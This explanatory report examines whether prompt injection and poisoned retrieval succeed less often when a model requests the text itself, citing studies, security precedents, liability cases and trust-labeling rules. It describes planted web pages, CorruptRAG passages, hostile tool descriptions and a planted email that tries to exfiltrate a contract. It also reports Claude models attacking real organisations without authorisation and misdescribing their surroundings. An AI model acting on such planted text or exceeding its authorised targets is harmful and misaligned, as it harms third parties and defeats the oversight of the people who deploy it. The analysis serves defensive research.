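If a model reads text more critically when it asked for it, a policy could relax its checks on requested text. In the two closest comparisons, attacks using planted text did work less often on models that ran their own searches. But those models could also gather more evidence and received it in a different format, so the request itself may not be why the attacks worked less often.

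### The same web page, supplied or searched for

Dong and colleagues wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful content, prompt injection and misinformation. Each case paired an ordinary question, such as which antivirus program protects best against ransomware, with a harmful result that an unreliable website might cause. A language model generated the unreliable website, and the researchers' software placed it after five genuine Google results.

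Each of the 17 models was tested on every case in two ways. In the first, software searched for the user's exact words and supplied the results automatically. In the second, the model could call a search tool up to three times and word the queries itself. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers against a checklist, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with each of two human reviewers at least 96% of the time.

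On average, the attack succeeded in 63.1% of trials when software supplied the results and in 49.3% when the model could search. The rate fell for all 17 models, by 2 to 35 percentage points. The table shows the rate with supplied results before each arrow and the rate with a search tool after it.

| Model | All five risks | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 90.5% → 77.8% | 88.9% → 79.4% | 96.7% → 90.6% |
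| **Kimi K2** | 81.9% → 47.2% | 84.1% → 47.2% | 91.0% → 60.6% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 76.8% → 71.3% | 58.3% → 68.7% | 89.7% → 83.9% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 66.8% → 64.8% | 75.6% → 69.3% | 75.0% → 76.1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 19.8% → 4.6% | 18.6% → 2.8% | 18.1% → 10.6% |
| **GPT-5** | 18.4% → 5.0% | 5.0% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 8.3% |
| **Average of all 17** | 63.1% → 49.3% | 55.3% → 45.5% | 72.9% → 61.4% |

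Prompt injection here means getting the model to include certain information in its answer. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an injected instruction could make an agent send an email or delete a file.

When the models could search for themselves, the attack success rate fell by a similar number of percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini. That eliminated more than three quarters of the successful attacks on Claude but only about a seventh of those on GPT-4.1-mini. DeepSeek-R1 barely improved, and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed injected instructions more often.

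The attacks' success depended much more on the model than on how the text reached it. The attacks worked on GPT-5 in 18.4% of trials when software supplied the search results. They worked on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released four months before GPT-5, in 77.3% of trials even when it ran its own searches.

Dong and colleagues also tested a deep-research design, which splits a question into several searches, runs up to three rounds of them and then writes an answer. Its average success rate of 38.9% covers only five models, so it isn't comparable with the other averages. For GPT-4.1-mini, the success rate was 90.5% with supplied results, 77.8% with a search tool and 57.4% with deep research. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 66.8%, 64.8% and 30.6%.

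Deep research protected GPT-4.1-mini much better against planted instructions than against false claims. The success rate of injection attacks fell from 79.4% with a search tool to 9.4% with deep research, but that of misinformation fell only from 90.6% to 77.2%. In deep research, one copy of the model reads each set of results and writes up what it found, and later steps build the answer from those write-ups. The write-ups may leave out planted instructions but keep false claims because they look like findings.

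In the deep research design, the copy of the model that reads the planted page hasn't searched for anything. Another part of the system writes the search query, and software hands over the results, just as in the design with the highest average. So the lower rates for deep research can't be due to the reader having asked for the page.

### One false passage in a store of Wikipedia articles

Korn controlled the comparison more tightly by using one model (GPT-5-mini), one document store and one planted passage per question. The test covered 921 questions for which the ten closest passages included a correct one. Plain RAG and the agent's search tool both returned ten passages.

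Korn used two kinds of planted passage: an ordinary false statement in the style of an encyclopedia, and a passage from CorruptRAG, the attack that presents accurate sources as outdated. The success rates in the table cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. For the ordinary passage, they also exclude questions where the system didn't retrieve it.

| | Plain RAG | Agent | Recursive system |
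|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers without an attack** | 92.0% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| **CorruptRAG passage retrieved** | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| **CorruptRAG attack succeeded** | 81.9% | 43.8% | 24.4% |
| **Ordinary false passage retrieved** | About 61.5% | About 61.5% | About 94.5% |
| **Ordinary false passage succeeded once retrieved** | 49.3% | 14.9% | 16.1% |

Plain RAG and the agent answered equally well without an attack, and their searches returned the planted passages equally often. The gaps between 81.9% and 43.8%, and between 49.3% and 14.9%, therefore arose after retrieval. This is the strongest evidence for trusting requested text more.

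The recursive system falls between the two routes because its software decided what to load and the model decided what to examine. The software loaded every passage from each Wikipedia article that appeared in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages. The model then wrote code to search and compare them, and called copies of itself to read parts of the collection. Korn can't tell whether the system resisted the planted passage better because genuine passages far outnumbered it or because of how the system compared them.

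In a fourth system, ten copies of the model each read one of the automatically retrieved passages and then debated the answer. CorruptRAG succeeded 45.5% of the time, close to the agent's 43.8%, although no model had requested the passages. This is weak evidence, because the debating system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. Still, it suggests that how a system processes passages can increase its resistance, as can letting the model request them.

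If asking for text made a model more critical of it, the agent should also be harder to persuade. Korn compared the two planted passages on questions where both were retrieved. Replacing the ordinary false statement with CorruptRAG's argument raised the success rate almost as much for the agent (30.2 percentage points) as for plain RAG (32.2). When the agent gave a wrong answer, it repeated one of the attack's typical words or phrases, such as "outdated", 63% of the time, compared with 34% for plain RAG.

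Korn's results come from one model, GPT-5-mini, answering short factual questions about Wikipedia, many of which it could probably answer from memory. Some correct answers under attack may therefore reflect recall more than judgment about sources.

### What else changes when a model searches

A model with a search tool can answer without using it and never see the planted page. Dong and colleagues calculated their success rates over all trials, so a trial without a search would count as a failed attack. Suppose the page was just as persuasive by either route. To explain the average difference, the share of trials without a search would have to be

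1 − 49.3 / 63.1 ≈ 0.22

or about 22%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have to be 77%. Many of the questions ask for current information, which gives a model a reason to search, so a figure that high seems unlikely. But skipped searches could account for a good part of the average difference.

Skipped searches can't explain Korn's results. Korn counted a passage as retrieved by the agent only if the agent's first search returned it. CorruptRAG's passages met this test on nearly every question, so the agent must have searched nearly every time.

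Extra evidence better explains both studies' results. In Dong and colleagues' main test, the planted page appeared only in the model's first search. A model that searched once saw one planted page among six, while a model that searched three times could see one among 16. The researchers designed the test this way to give the model a chance to discount the page after further searches.

They also ran a version that forced the model to search exactly three times and moved the planted page between searches. The attack worked better when the page arrived in the third search than in the first. The model had requested every search in both cases, so the request can't explain the difference. After the third search, the model couldn't look for anything that contradicted the page. It may also have given more weight to whatever it read last.

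When software supplied the results automatically, the attack also became less successful as the number of results increased. An operator can therefore get some of the same protection without letting the model search.

The protection depends on the extra evidence being genuine. *ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack on fact-checking systems that uses five planted passages for each claim. The attack succeeded 88% to 94% of the time against an agent that wrote its own queries and read five passages per search. On three of four datasets, it succeeded more often against this agent than against a fact-checker that searched only once. The agent's searches found at least 98% of the planted passages, so another search would often have returned more of the attacker's text. Zou and colleagues' agent resisted better than a system that simply inserted retrieved text into the prompt, but it may have missed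 some of the planted texts.

Planted text can also affect the searches meant to check it. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which studies malicious retrieval systems, points out that the passages an agent reads can change its next query and whether it keeps searching. If a planted review says that an independent laboratory has confirmed its claims, the agent may search for that laboratory and find another page by the same attacker, or decide it has enough evidence and stop.

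Dong and colleagues' method for choosing test cases may also have favored the model with a search tool. They kept only cases that had misled a baseline agent running on Qwen3-8B. In a later test with a similar filter, software supplied that agent's search results automatically. If the main filter also used supplied results, it selected attacks known to work in that design, and some of them would work less well in another, such as one where the model has a search tool.

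Models can also question text they didn't ask for. Dong and colleagues examined summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning in 842 trials where software supplied the search results, so the model didn't run the search itself. The model discussed the credibility of its sources in 715 trials, and the attack succeeded in 15% of those, compared with 35% of the rest. The difference may partly reflect which questions led the model to discuss credibility.

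### How to test the request alone

To isolate the effect of the request, researchers would run two versions of an experiment. In one, the model would issue the search, and in the other, the software would insert the results unasked. Both versions would use the same model, question, planted page and genuine pages, with the pages in the same order and at the same place in the context, and neither would allow further searches. The researchers would count only trials in which the planted page was in the context.

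Researchers could test this with one recorded search. They would let a model search freely and save its query and the results, including a page with planted text. Some fresh copies of the model would receive the saved conversation, including the query. Others would receive a conversation in which the software had added the same results automatically. Any difference in the attack's success rate between the two groups would come from what the conversation showed about who had requested the results.

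If software writes exactly the query the model would have written, in the same format, the two contexts are identical. The probabilities of whatever the model writes next are then identical too, because the model has no separate memory of having made a choice. An experiment that matches the contexts this closely therefore can't find any effect of who wrote the query.

Asking for text can therefore change the model's response only by changing its context. The query and the reasoning behind it may stay in the context, the search may return different pages, and the model may search again. In the comparisons by Dong and colleagues and by Korn, several of these factors can change at once.

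Korn proposes isolating the effect of extra evidence by giving plain RAG and the agent 10, 50 or 100 passages per retrieval. If plain RAG resisted planted text as well as the agent once it had more passages, extra evidence would explain much of the agent's advantage. The test would not show whether a visible request makes a model more or less trusting.

### Why a tool's facts persuade more than its instructions

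Several studies from 2026 compare how models respond to the same or similar text in different parts of a conversation. None isolates the effect of requesting the text, because either the model appears to have made a request in every version or the apparent source of the text changes too. But they do show that text affects a model differently when it arrives as a tool's output, which is how most requested text arrives.

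In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the code assigned to an invented item and let it choose one of three codes or abstain. When a tool result contained a wrong code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. When the same kind of claim appeared as an earlier statement by the assistant, the model never adopted it.

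The tool's advantage disappeared in a third study. Bronder told Claude in advance to inspect two records, then put both in the same user turn, one as a tool result and the other as ordinary text. Claude adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the ordinary text did. It seems to have used whichever record the task told it to use. This was reasonable, and not necessarily gullible, since Claude had no other source for the code.

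Bronder's study can't show what happens when the model hasn't requested the text, because every version included a request. Bronder wrote that tool call into the conversation beforehand, but this alone doesn't necessarily invalidate the test, since a scripted request looks the same to the model as a real one.

In an earlier run, Bronder gave Claude a tool that checked the code against a reliable source. Claude used it in all 144 conversations and gave none of the 96 false codes. This run used different instructions and let Claude check without penalty, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others, but it shows that one independent source can completely counteract a false claim.

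*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep a correct answer when a tool returns a wrong one. Each model first answered factual questions without any outside text. When the study's four instruction-trained models had answered correctly and then saw a wrong tool result, they kept their correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. The researchers read 120 answers given after a wrong tool result, and none mentioned the conflict.

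They then presented the same values in the form of passages from a document search. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repeated wrong values 35 percentage points less often, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 11 points less often, while three other small models showed no clear difference. Llama also became 12 points less likely to follow correct values, so it relied less on the supplied values in general and did not get better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. The prompts told the model that it had called the tool or retrieved the passage itself, so this test also compares formats rather than requested and unrequested text.

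Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's own first view survives when an outside source suggests a different answer. If q is the probability the model gives an answer before seeing the suggestion and p is the probability afterwards, their formula for a right answer and a suggested wrong one is

p(right) / p(wrong) = (q(right) / q(wrong))^w / E

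Here E measures how strongly the suggestion pulls the model towards the wrong answer, and w is the weight on the model's starting view. An ideal reasoner would have w = 1. Across nine models doing arithmetic, w ranged from 0.20 to 0.65.

If a model starts out thinking the right answer is 20 times as likely as the wrong one, that ratio shrinks to 20^0.65 ≈ 7 with w = 0.65 and to about 1.8 with w = 0.20, even before counting the suggestion's own effect. Kawada and Kellis found that w was lower when the suggestion came from a tool than when it came from a user, which means the models gave up more of their own view to a tool.

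In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) put identical malicious instructions in either a user's message or a tool's output, with the same tools available in both cases. They tested ten models, including five that their developers had trained specifically for work as agents. Attacks through the tool's output succeeded less often than those through the user's message, by an average of 19.4 percentage points for the agent models and 26.7 for the others.

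Malicious instructions succeeded much more often in a tool's description than in its output. The rates were 53.3% and 6.7% against the agent models, and 46.0% and 16.7% against the other models. The two sets of cases differed, so some of the gap may come from the attacks themselves. As in ContextLeak, the more dangerous text is the description, which the model didn't request. A policy that labeled everything from a tool alike would miss this difference.

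These results fit the way developers train models to treat a tool's output as information, not as instructions. This training should make injected instructions in requested text less effective, but it doesn't teach models to check that text for false facts and may even make them more likely to rely on such facts.

The format can therefore help explain why injection fell from 55.3% to 45.5% in Dong and colleagues' study when models could search. It is a poor explanation for the similar drop in misinformation, from 72.9% to 61.4%. Further searches are a more likely cause of that drop, because they can turn up pages that contradict a false claim.

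### Results from newer models

The newest models in Dong and colleagues' comparison date from autumn 2025, and Korn used GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Later models resist injected instructions better, but the published results for them don't show whether it matters how the text reaches the model.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports safety-test figures that OpenAI added to GPT-5.6's system card in August. OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find weaknesses in other models. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the Sol version. Indirect attacks, which reached the model through a tool, succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

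The 0.05% and 3.77% figures come from tests that used different attacks in different settings, and a direct attack comes from the user while retrieved text comes from a document store. The gap therefore doesn't show that requested text is 75 times as dangerous as retrieved text. The averages for indirect attacks also combine emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses. Separate figures would help operators choose which sources to restrict, although they would still reflect differences between the sources as well as in how the text reached the model.

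OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the model may resist unfamiliar attacks less well. But one known technique, Fake Chain-of-Thought, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against Sol.

Even the low average leaves room for a patient attacker. If each attempt had a 3.77% chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed is

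1 − (1 − 0.0377)^50 ≈ 0.85

or about 85%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that ignores one hostile email will probably ignore a near copy of it. An attacker who can vary the emails has a better chance, whether the system inserts them or the model opens them itself.

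## Who answers for what the model chose to load?

Even a model that resists most planted text will sometimes act on it. Suppose a company's assistant pays a printing firm's invoice into a stranger's account because an email said the bank details had changed. The company will want to know which text caused the payment. Its engineers will ask whether the model judged the email badly or did as well as anyone could have with the same information. Its lawyers will ask who has to cover the loss.

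If the model chose to search for the email, engineers may learn something about its judgement, and the record of the search helps establish the cause. But this doesn't settle who should pay, because people gave the model its tools and decided what it could search, just as people choose the retriever and the document store when software inserts text automatically.

### Finding the text that caused the action

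One way to test for a cause is to remove it and see whether the effect still happens. An investigator who has a saved copy of the context can run the model on it many times, with and without the suspect text. If C is the context, a is the action and x is the text, then

effect(x) = P(a | C) − P(a | C without x)

If the model makes the payment in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in 1 of 20 without it, the effect is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the email is very probably the cause. The test can fail when an attacker has planted two emails and either is enough to trigger the payment. Removing only one doesn't prevent the payment, so both appear harmless until the investigator removes them together.

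The test requires the saved context, which is easier to keep when the model makes a tool call. The call includes the tool's name and the query, and the result normally follows in the same conversation. When software pastes passages into the user's message, a careless developer may save only the user's question and the model's answer. The answer alone can be useless because a passage may include an instruction not to mention it. The EchoLeak email contained such an instruction for Copilot.

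But developers can log automatic retrieval just as fully, including the query, the passages and their scores. Requested context has the better record because of how developers usually build these systems.

### Does choosing a source make the model answerable for it?

People often treat choice as a reason for blame. A journalist who relies on a bad source answers for the error more than a newsreader who reads an editor's script, because the journalist could have picked another source. By the same reasoning, a model that opens a bad page from ten search results would be more responsible for the mistake than a model that finds the page already in its context, because the first model could have opened a different page.

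The comparison works best when nobody has deceived the model. Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave she can take. The assistant can search both the company handbook and the web, and it repeats a figure from a forum post about another country. The model chose its source badly, so the engineers know what to fix. But the employee can't get compensation from the model, and the company decided to let it answer questions about company policy from the open web.

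A false description makes the model's choice of a tool much less blameworthy. Suppose the model picks a currency tool to convert an invoice into dollars. The tool's description says it needs the whole invoice to calculate tax, but the tool sends the invoice to an attacker. The model chose the tool, but the text that steered its choice was already in the context, as in ContextLeak. The model might have noticed that a currency converter needs only an amount and two currencies. Most of the responsibility still belongs to the publisher who lied, and some to whoever installed the tool without checking it.

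A model can also misjudge context it didn't choose to load. If software inserts the email with the printer's new bank details, the model can still compare the account number with the one in the company's address book, or ask the user before paying. In Dong and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini often questioned the credibility of web results that software had supplied, so it is reasonable to expect a model to make such checks.

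A fair assessment of the model's judgement therefore has to cover everything it could have noticed or checked before acting. Choosing the source gives the model at most one more chance to avoid the error.

### Clicks, downloads and confused deputies

Web browsers treat some actions differently depending on who started them. A page normally can't open a pop-up window or fill the whole screen unless the user has just clicked or pressed a key. That input is evidence that the user wants something to happen, and it counts for only a few seconds.

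Windows treats downloaded files according to their origin. A browser that saves a file from the internet normally attaches a hidden label, known as the Mark of the Web, and Microsoft Word opens a document with that label in a restricted mode. A user's choice to download a file isn't evidence that the file is safe, and the label is the same whether the user clicked a download link or the page started the download by itself.

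This precedent would support giving a model's requests extra freedom only if a request resembled a click. A click comes from the user, whose wishes the browser is supposed to carry out. Attackers can still misuse clicks through clickjacking, in which a hostile page places an invisible button from another site over something harmless, so the user clicks the button unknowingly. A model's request is even weaker evidence of what the user wants, because it comes from a delegate that may have just read an attacker's page.

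Computer security calls this the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), which applies Hardy's idea to AI agents, dates the accident to 1977. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

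The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. He also asks who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but in his account it became wrong when the operators gave the compiler permission to write in the directory.

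An AI assistant can fail in the same way. An employee has permission to read the payroll file, so her assistant does too. A hostile web page names the file, the assistant requests it, and the permission check passes. The log will correctly record that the model requested the file, but the employee never wanted it opened.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. An employee who wants a summary of one report would give the assistant a capability for that report and nothing else. The hostile page could still name the payroll file, but the assistant would have no permission to open it. Capabilities protect less when a task needs both files, because planted text may lead the model to use the wrong one. Trust labels are meant to track that influence. Rajani, Garg and Rezk connect the two approaches in *On access control, capabilities,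 their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They formally define when a program is free of confused deputy attacks and relate that definition to information-flow integrity.

### Tracing each action to a user's instruction

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different comparison between agents and compilers. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves as the source code prescribes. The paper argues that an agent should likewise do what its user intended, and that developers need a definition of this before they can say whether an agent is secure.

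Under Instruction Integrity, one part of their definition, every action "must be causally attributable to an instruction from an authenticated user". A model's request alone can't satisfy this. If the log shows that the assistant opened the payroll file, the investigator still has to find an earlier request from the employee that required it. The same applies if software inserted the file automatically.

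The rule has an exception for delegated trust. If a user tells an agent to follow a recipe, the recipe's instructions count as authorised within the scope of that request. That scope can be hard to determine. An employee who writes "deal with my inbox" has arguably authorised the assistant to answer a meeting invitation but not to send money to a stranger who emails asking for it, even though the employee never specified that limit.

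Tracing the action alone also misses part of the invoice fraud. The user did ask the assistant to pay the printer, and only the account number came from the stranger. Qu and colleagues cover this kind of gap with Data Flow Integrity, which restricts what data may enter a tool's inputs according to where it came from and where it would go. Tool Integrity requires each tool to do only what it declares. Judgment Integrity concerns the quality of the agent's decisions, and they express it as

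J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the untrusted data the agent must read, and J is the agent's decision. The symbol δ is a change to the data that wouldn't alter a correct reasoner's answer, and ⊕ means applying it. Suppose an agent reviewing a scientific paper gives it 6 out of 10. The paper's author then adds a sentence saying that leading experts consider it the best work in the field, and the score rises to 8. The agent has failed the test because the research is no better.

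This standard helps decide whether a model judged badly, however the data arrived. It helps less with false facts. A careful reader with no other source would also repeat the hotel limit that an attacker had altered in the company wiki. By this standard, the agent judged correctly even though its answer was wrong. The responsibility lies with the attacker and perhaps with whoever let the attacker edit the page.

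No existing defence meets the whole definition. Qu and colleagues examined eleven and found that only one, CaMeL, fully enforced both Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity. CaMeL works out which tools to call from the user's request alone, so untrusted text can't change the plan. This design severely limits an agent whose next step has to depend on what it reads, and it doesn't stop a flattering sentence from raising a paper's score. Qu and colleagues present their definition as an ideal to measure defences against, and accept that current systems can't fully satisfy it.

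### How Anthropic divided the blame for four break-ins

In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic had to distinguish the effects of a bad setup from those of bad decisions. The models had been instructed to attack a fictional target, so these cases differ from prompt injection, but they raise the same questions about cause, judgement and responsibility. Anthropic described three of the incidents that July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found a fourth in August.

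An outside partner had built all the tests. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and none of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. In its September assessment, Anthropic still considered the misconfiguration the proximate cause but added a second failure, the models' own misaligned behaviour, which it had not found in testing before release.

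The change came partly from experiments much like the removal test. Researchers edited the evidence the models saw, then reran them from chosen points in the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Missing information is therefore a better excuse for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5.

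Another experiment shows that requesting evidence doesn't ensure that a model will weigh it well. Mythos 5 made tool calls whose outputs pointed to the real internet, yet it kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output by itself, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The copies saw none of the earlier conversation, so the request alone can't explain the difference.

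The model's stated reasons were also a poor guide for investigators. Anthropic says that in July it should have avoided making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. One of its monitoring systems, a language model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A log of what a model requested is therefore valuable, but investigators should treat the model's explanation of why it made the request with more caution.

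Anthropic also traced part of the problem to its own choices. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises in respecting boundaries, partly because employees found that version much more usable. It now thinks leaving out those exercises was a mistake. So the partner was responsible for the open connection and Anthropic for the model it had trained, even though the model chose every step of the attack.

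Anthropic thinks fixing the configuration would have prevented these four incidents. But its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. So poor judgement can cause harm even when the access is intentional.

### What the law has settled so far

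In the best-known legal case on a chatbot's mistakes, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation in February 2024. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said he could apply after his trip but, according to a case summary by DWW, also gave him a link to a page that contradicted this.

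Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, saying it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). It also found that Moffatt had acted reasonably in relying on the chatbot without checking its answer elsewhere on the same website. So Air Canada, as the publisher, remained responsible even though Moffatt had a link to a better source and chose to rely on the chatbot.

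The case is weaker as a precedent for language models. Sookman later added that the chatbot reportedly wasn't built with AI, in which case the decision only confirms an older rule that organisations answer for their automated tools. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's nature. Sookman expects future defendants to argue that they trained and tested a system carefully, even though it gave a wrong answer. How the information reached the model could then be evidence of whether the company took care. A company would find it harder to show care if it let its assistant take fares from the open web when it had a correct page of its own.

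US legislators are considering rules that would put more responsibility on model developers. In November 2026, three members of Congress announced the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft isn't law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

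Liability for unintended actions wouldn't depend on whether the model had requested the text that misled it. But it could fall on a company that chose neither the document store nor the tools. If a hotel chain connects someone else's model to a wiki that anyone can edit, the chain can usually prevent the resulting errors more easily than the model's developer can. Europe hasn't settled how to divide responsibility in such cases. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps this left.

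The EU's AI Act addresses records more directly, requiring high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. The organisations that supply or use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

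The Act lists minimum contents for these logs only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include which database the system checked. The Act has no such list for passages from a document store, and an ordinary office assistant usually isn't a high-risk system anyway. So if a company wants to be able to explain a bad payment, it has to decide on its own to save the text the model read and to record where the text came from and whether the software or the model loaded it.

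## What a rule based on the route would do in practice

A company might have an assistant that answers staff questions and can send email. When an employee asks a question, software searches the staff handbook, the shared drive and her mailbox, and inserts up to ten passages that score above a similarity threshold into the model's context. The model itself can also search her mailbox and open messages.

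An attacker sends one employee an email about hotel bookings. The email contains an instruction to send her latest contract to an outside address and a false claim that the company now pays up to $500 a night for hotels. The handbook's limit is $150.

On Monday she asks the assistant for the hotel limit and tells it to email the answer to a colleague. The planted email resembles her question, so it is among the ten highest-scoring passages. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, she asks the assistant to go through her unread messages and forward the urgent ones to her manager. No passage scores above the threshold, so the software inserts nothing, but the model opens the planted email as it works through the inbox.

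### Four rules for the same email

Under each of the four rules below, any email the assistant tries to send from a tainted context waits for the employee's approval. The rules differ in what taints the context.

The origin rule treats the attacker's email as untrusted and the handbook as trusted, however they arrive. Of the two route rules, taken here in their purest form, one treats everything the software inserts as untrusted and everything the model opens as trusted, and the other does the reverse.

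The mixed rule labels text by origin, but the route determines when checks run, what the log records and whether the model can decline to read. The software checks each retrieved passage before inserting it and leaves it out if an outsider could have written it. When the model searches the mailbox, it first gets a list showing each message's verified sender address, date and trust label, and it may leave a message unopened. The list omits subject lines because senders write them. The log records the passages and their scores when the software inserts text, and what was already in the context when the model requests it.

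| Rule | Monday: the email matches the question | Tuesday: the model opens the email |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin only** | Outgoing email waits for approval | Outgoing email waits for approval |
| **Strict on retrieved text** | Outgoing email waits for approval | The contract can go out |
| **Strict on requested text** | The contract can go out | Outgoing email waits for approval |
| **Mixed** | The planted email stays out, and the answer goes at once | Outgoing email waits for approval |

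The contract goes out only if the model follows the planted instruction, but where the table shows that it can go out, nothing outside the model would stop it. The attacker doesn't need to know which route rule the company uses, because a single email in the mailbox can reach the model by either route.

Approval does little about the false hotel limit. Under every rule except the mixed one, the model reads both $150 and $500 on Monday. An employee who had to ask for the limit may not notice the wrong figure in a draft. The mixed rule keeps the false figure out only because an outsider wrote it. If a staff member had altered the handbook, the software would insert the altered page.

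Each rule also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. A rule that is strict about retrieved text delays Monday's email even if all ten passages come from the handbook, and one that is strict about requested text delays an email because the model opened the employee's own notes. The mixed rule requires accurate records of who can write to each source, and it can leave out useful messages from outside.

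### How quickly labels spread

If a share u of the available text is untrusted and each of k passages is an independent draw, the chance that at least one of them taints the context is

1 − (1 − u)^k

If 5% of the text is untrusted, ten inserted passages taint 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% of contexts, while two opened files taint 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%. The difference comes from the number of items, so a search by the model that returned ten full passages would also taint 40%. The share rises in longer conversations, and three questions with ten new passages each would taint about 79%.

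Real passages aren't independent. A question about parental leave may bring up ten handbook passages, and a question about a supplier may bring up ten outside emails. This clustering lowers the share of tainted contexts. In the extreme case, where each set of ten is either all trusted or all untrusted, only 5% of contexts would be tainted.

To compare the rules, suppose the assistant handles 100 tasks that each end with an email. In 70 of them the software inserts ten passages, and in the other 30 the model opens two files. If 5% of the items are untrusted and independent, the expected results are:

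| Rule | Tasks that wait for approval | Tasks with untrusted text and no check |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin only** | 31 | 0 |
| **Strict on retrieved text** | 70 | 3 |
| **Strict on requested text** | 30 | 28 |
| **Mixed** | 3 | 0 |

Each route rule interrupts many harmless tasks and still misses some risky ones. The figure for the mixed rule may be too low, because some of the 70 tasks may need the outside text that the software left out. If the model had to open an outside email in ten of them, 13 tasks would wait for approval, still fewer than half as many as under the origin rule.

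An attacker can make the origin rule far more disruptive by sending emails aimed at the questions that staff ask most often. Targeting the top twenty would cost about $4 at the lowest price in Chang and colleagues' study, $0.21 per question, provided the attacker knows enough about the embedding model. The emails need no instruction or false claim, so a filter for hostile text would not detect them. They still taint every context they enter, and the assistant then has to ask for approval before sending any email on those subjects. The attacker may want only the disruption, or may wait until employees have started approving requests without reading them.

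The mixed rule keeps these emails out of automatic retrieval, but they could still taint a context if the model searched the mailbox and the search tool returned the full text of each message instead of a list.

### Hiding text from the model that plans

An assistant can't always leave an outside message unopened, because many tasks need its contents. Some designs let an assistant use untrusted text without showing it to the model that decides what to do.

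In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

Suppose the employee wants a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model has the controller display VAR2. Throughout, the privileged model receives only the two names, not the text of the email or the summary.

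The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's output only when software can verify that output, for example by checking that it is one category from a fixed list. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". The design is complicated to build, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. A hostile summary could also persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

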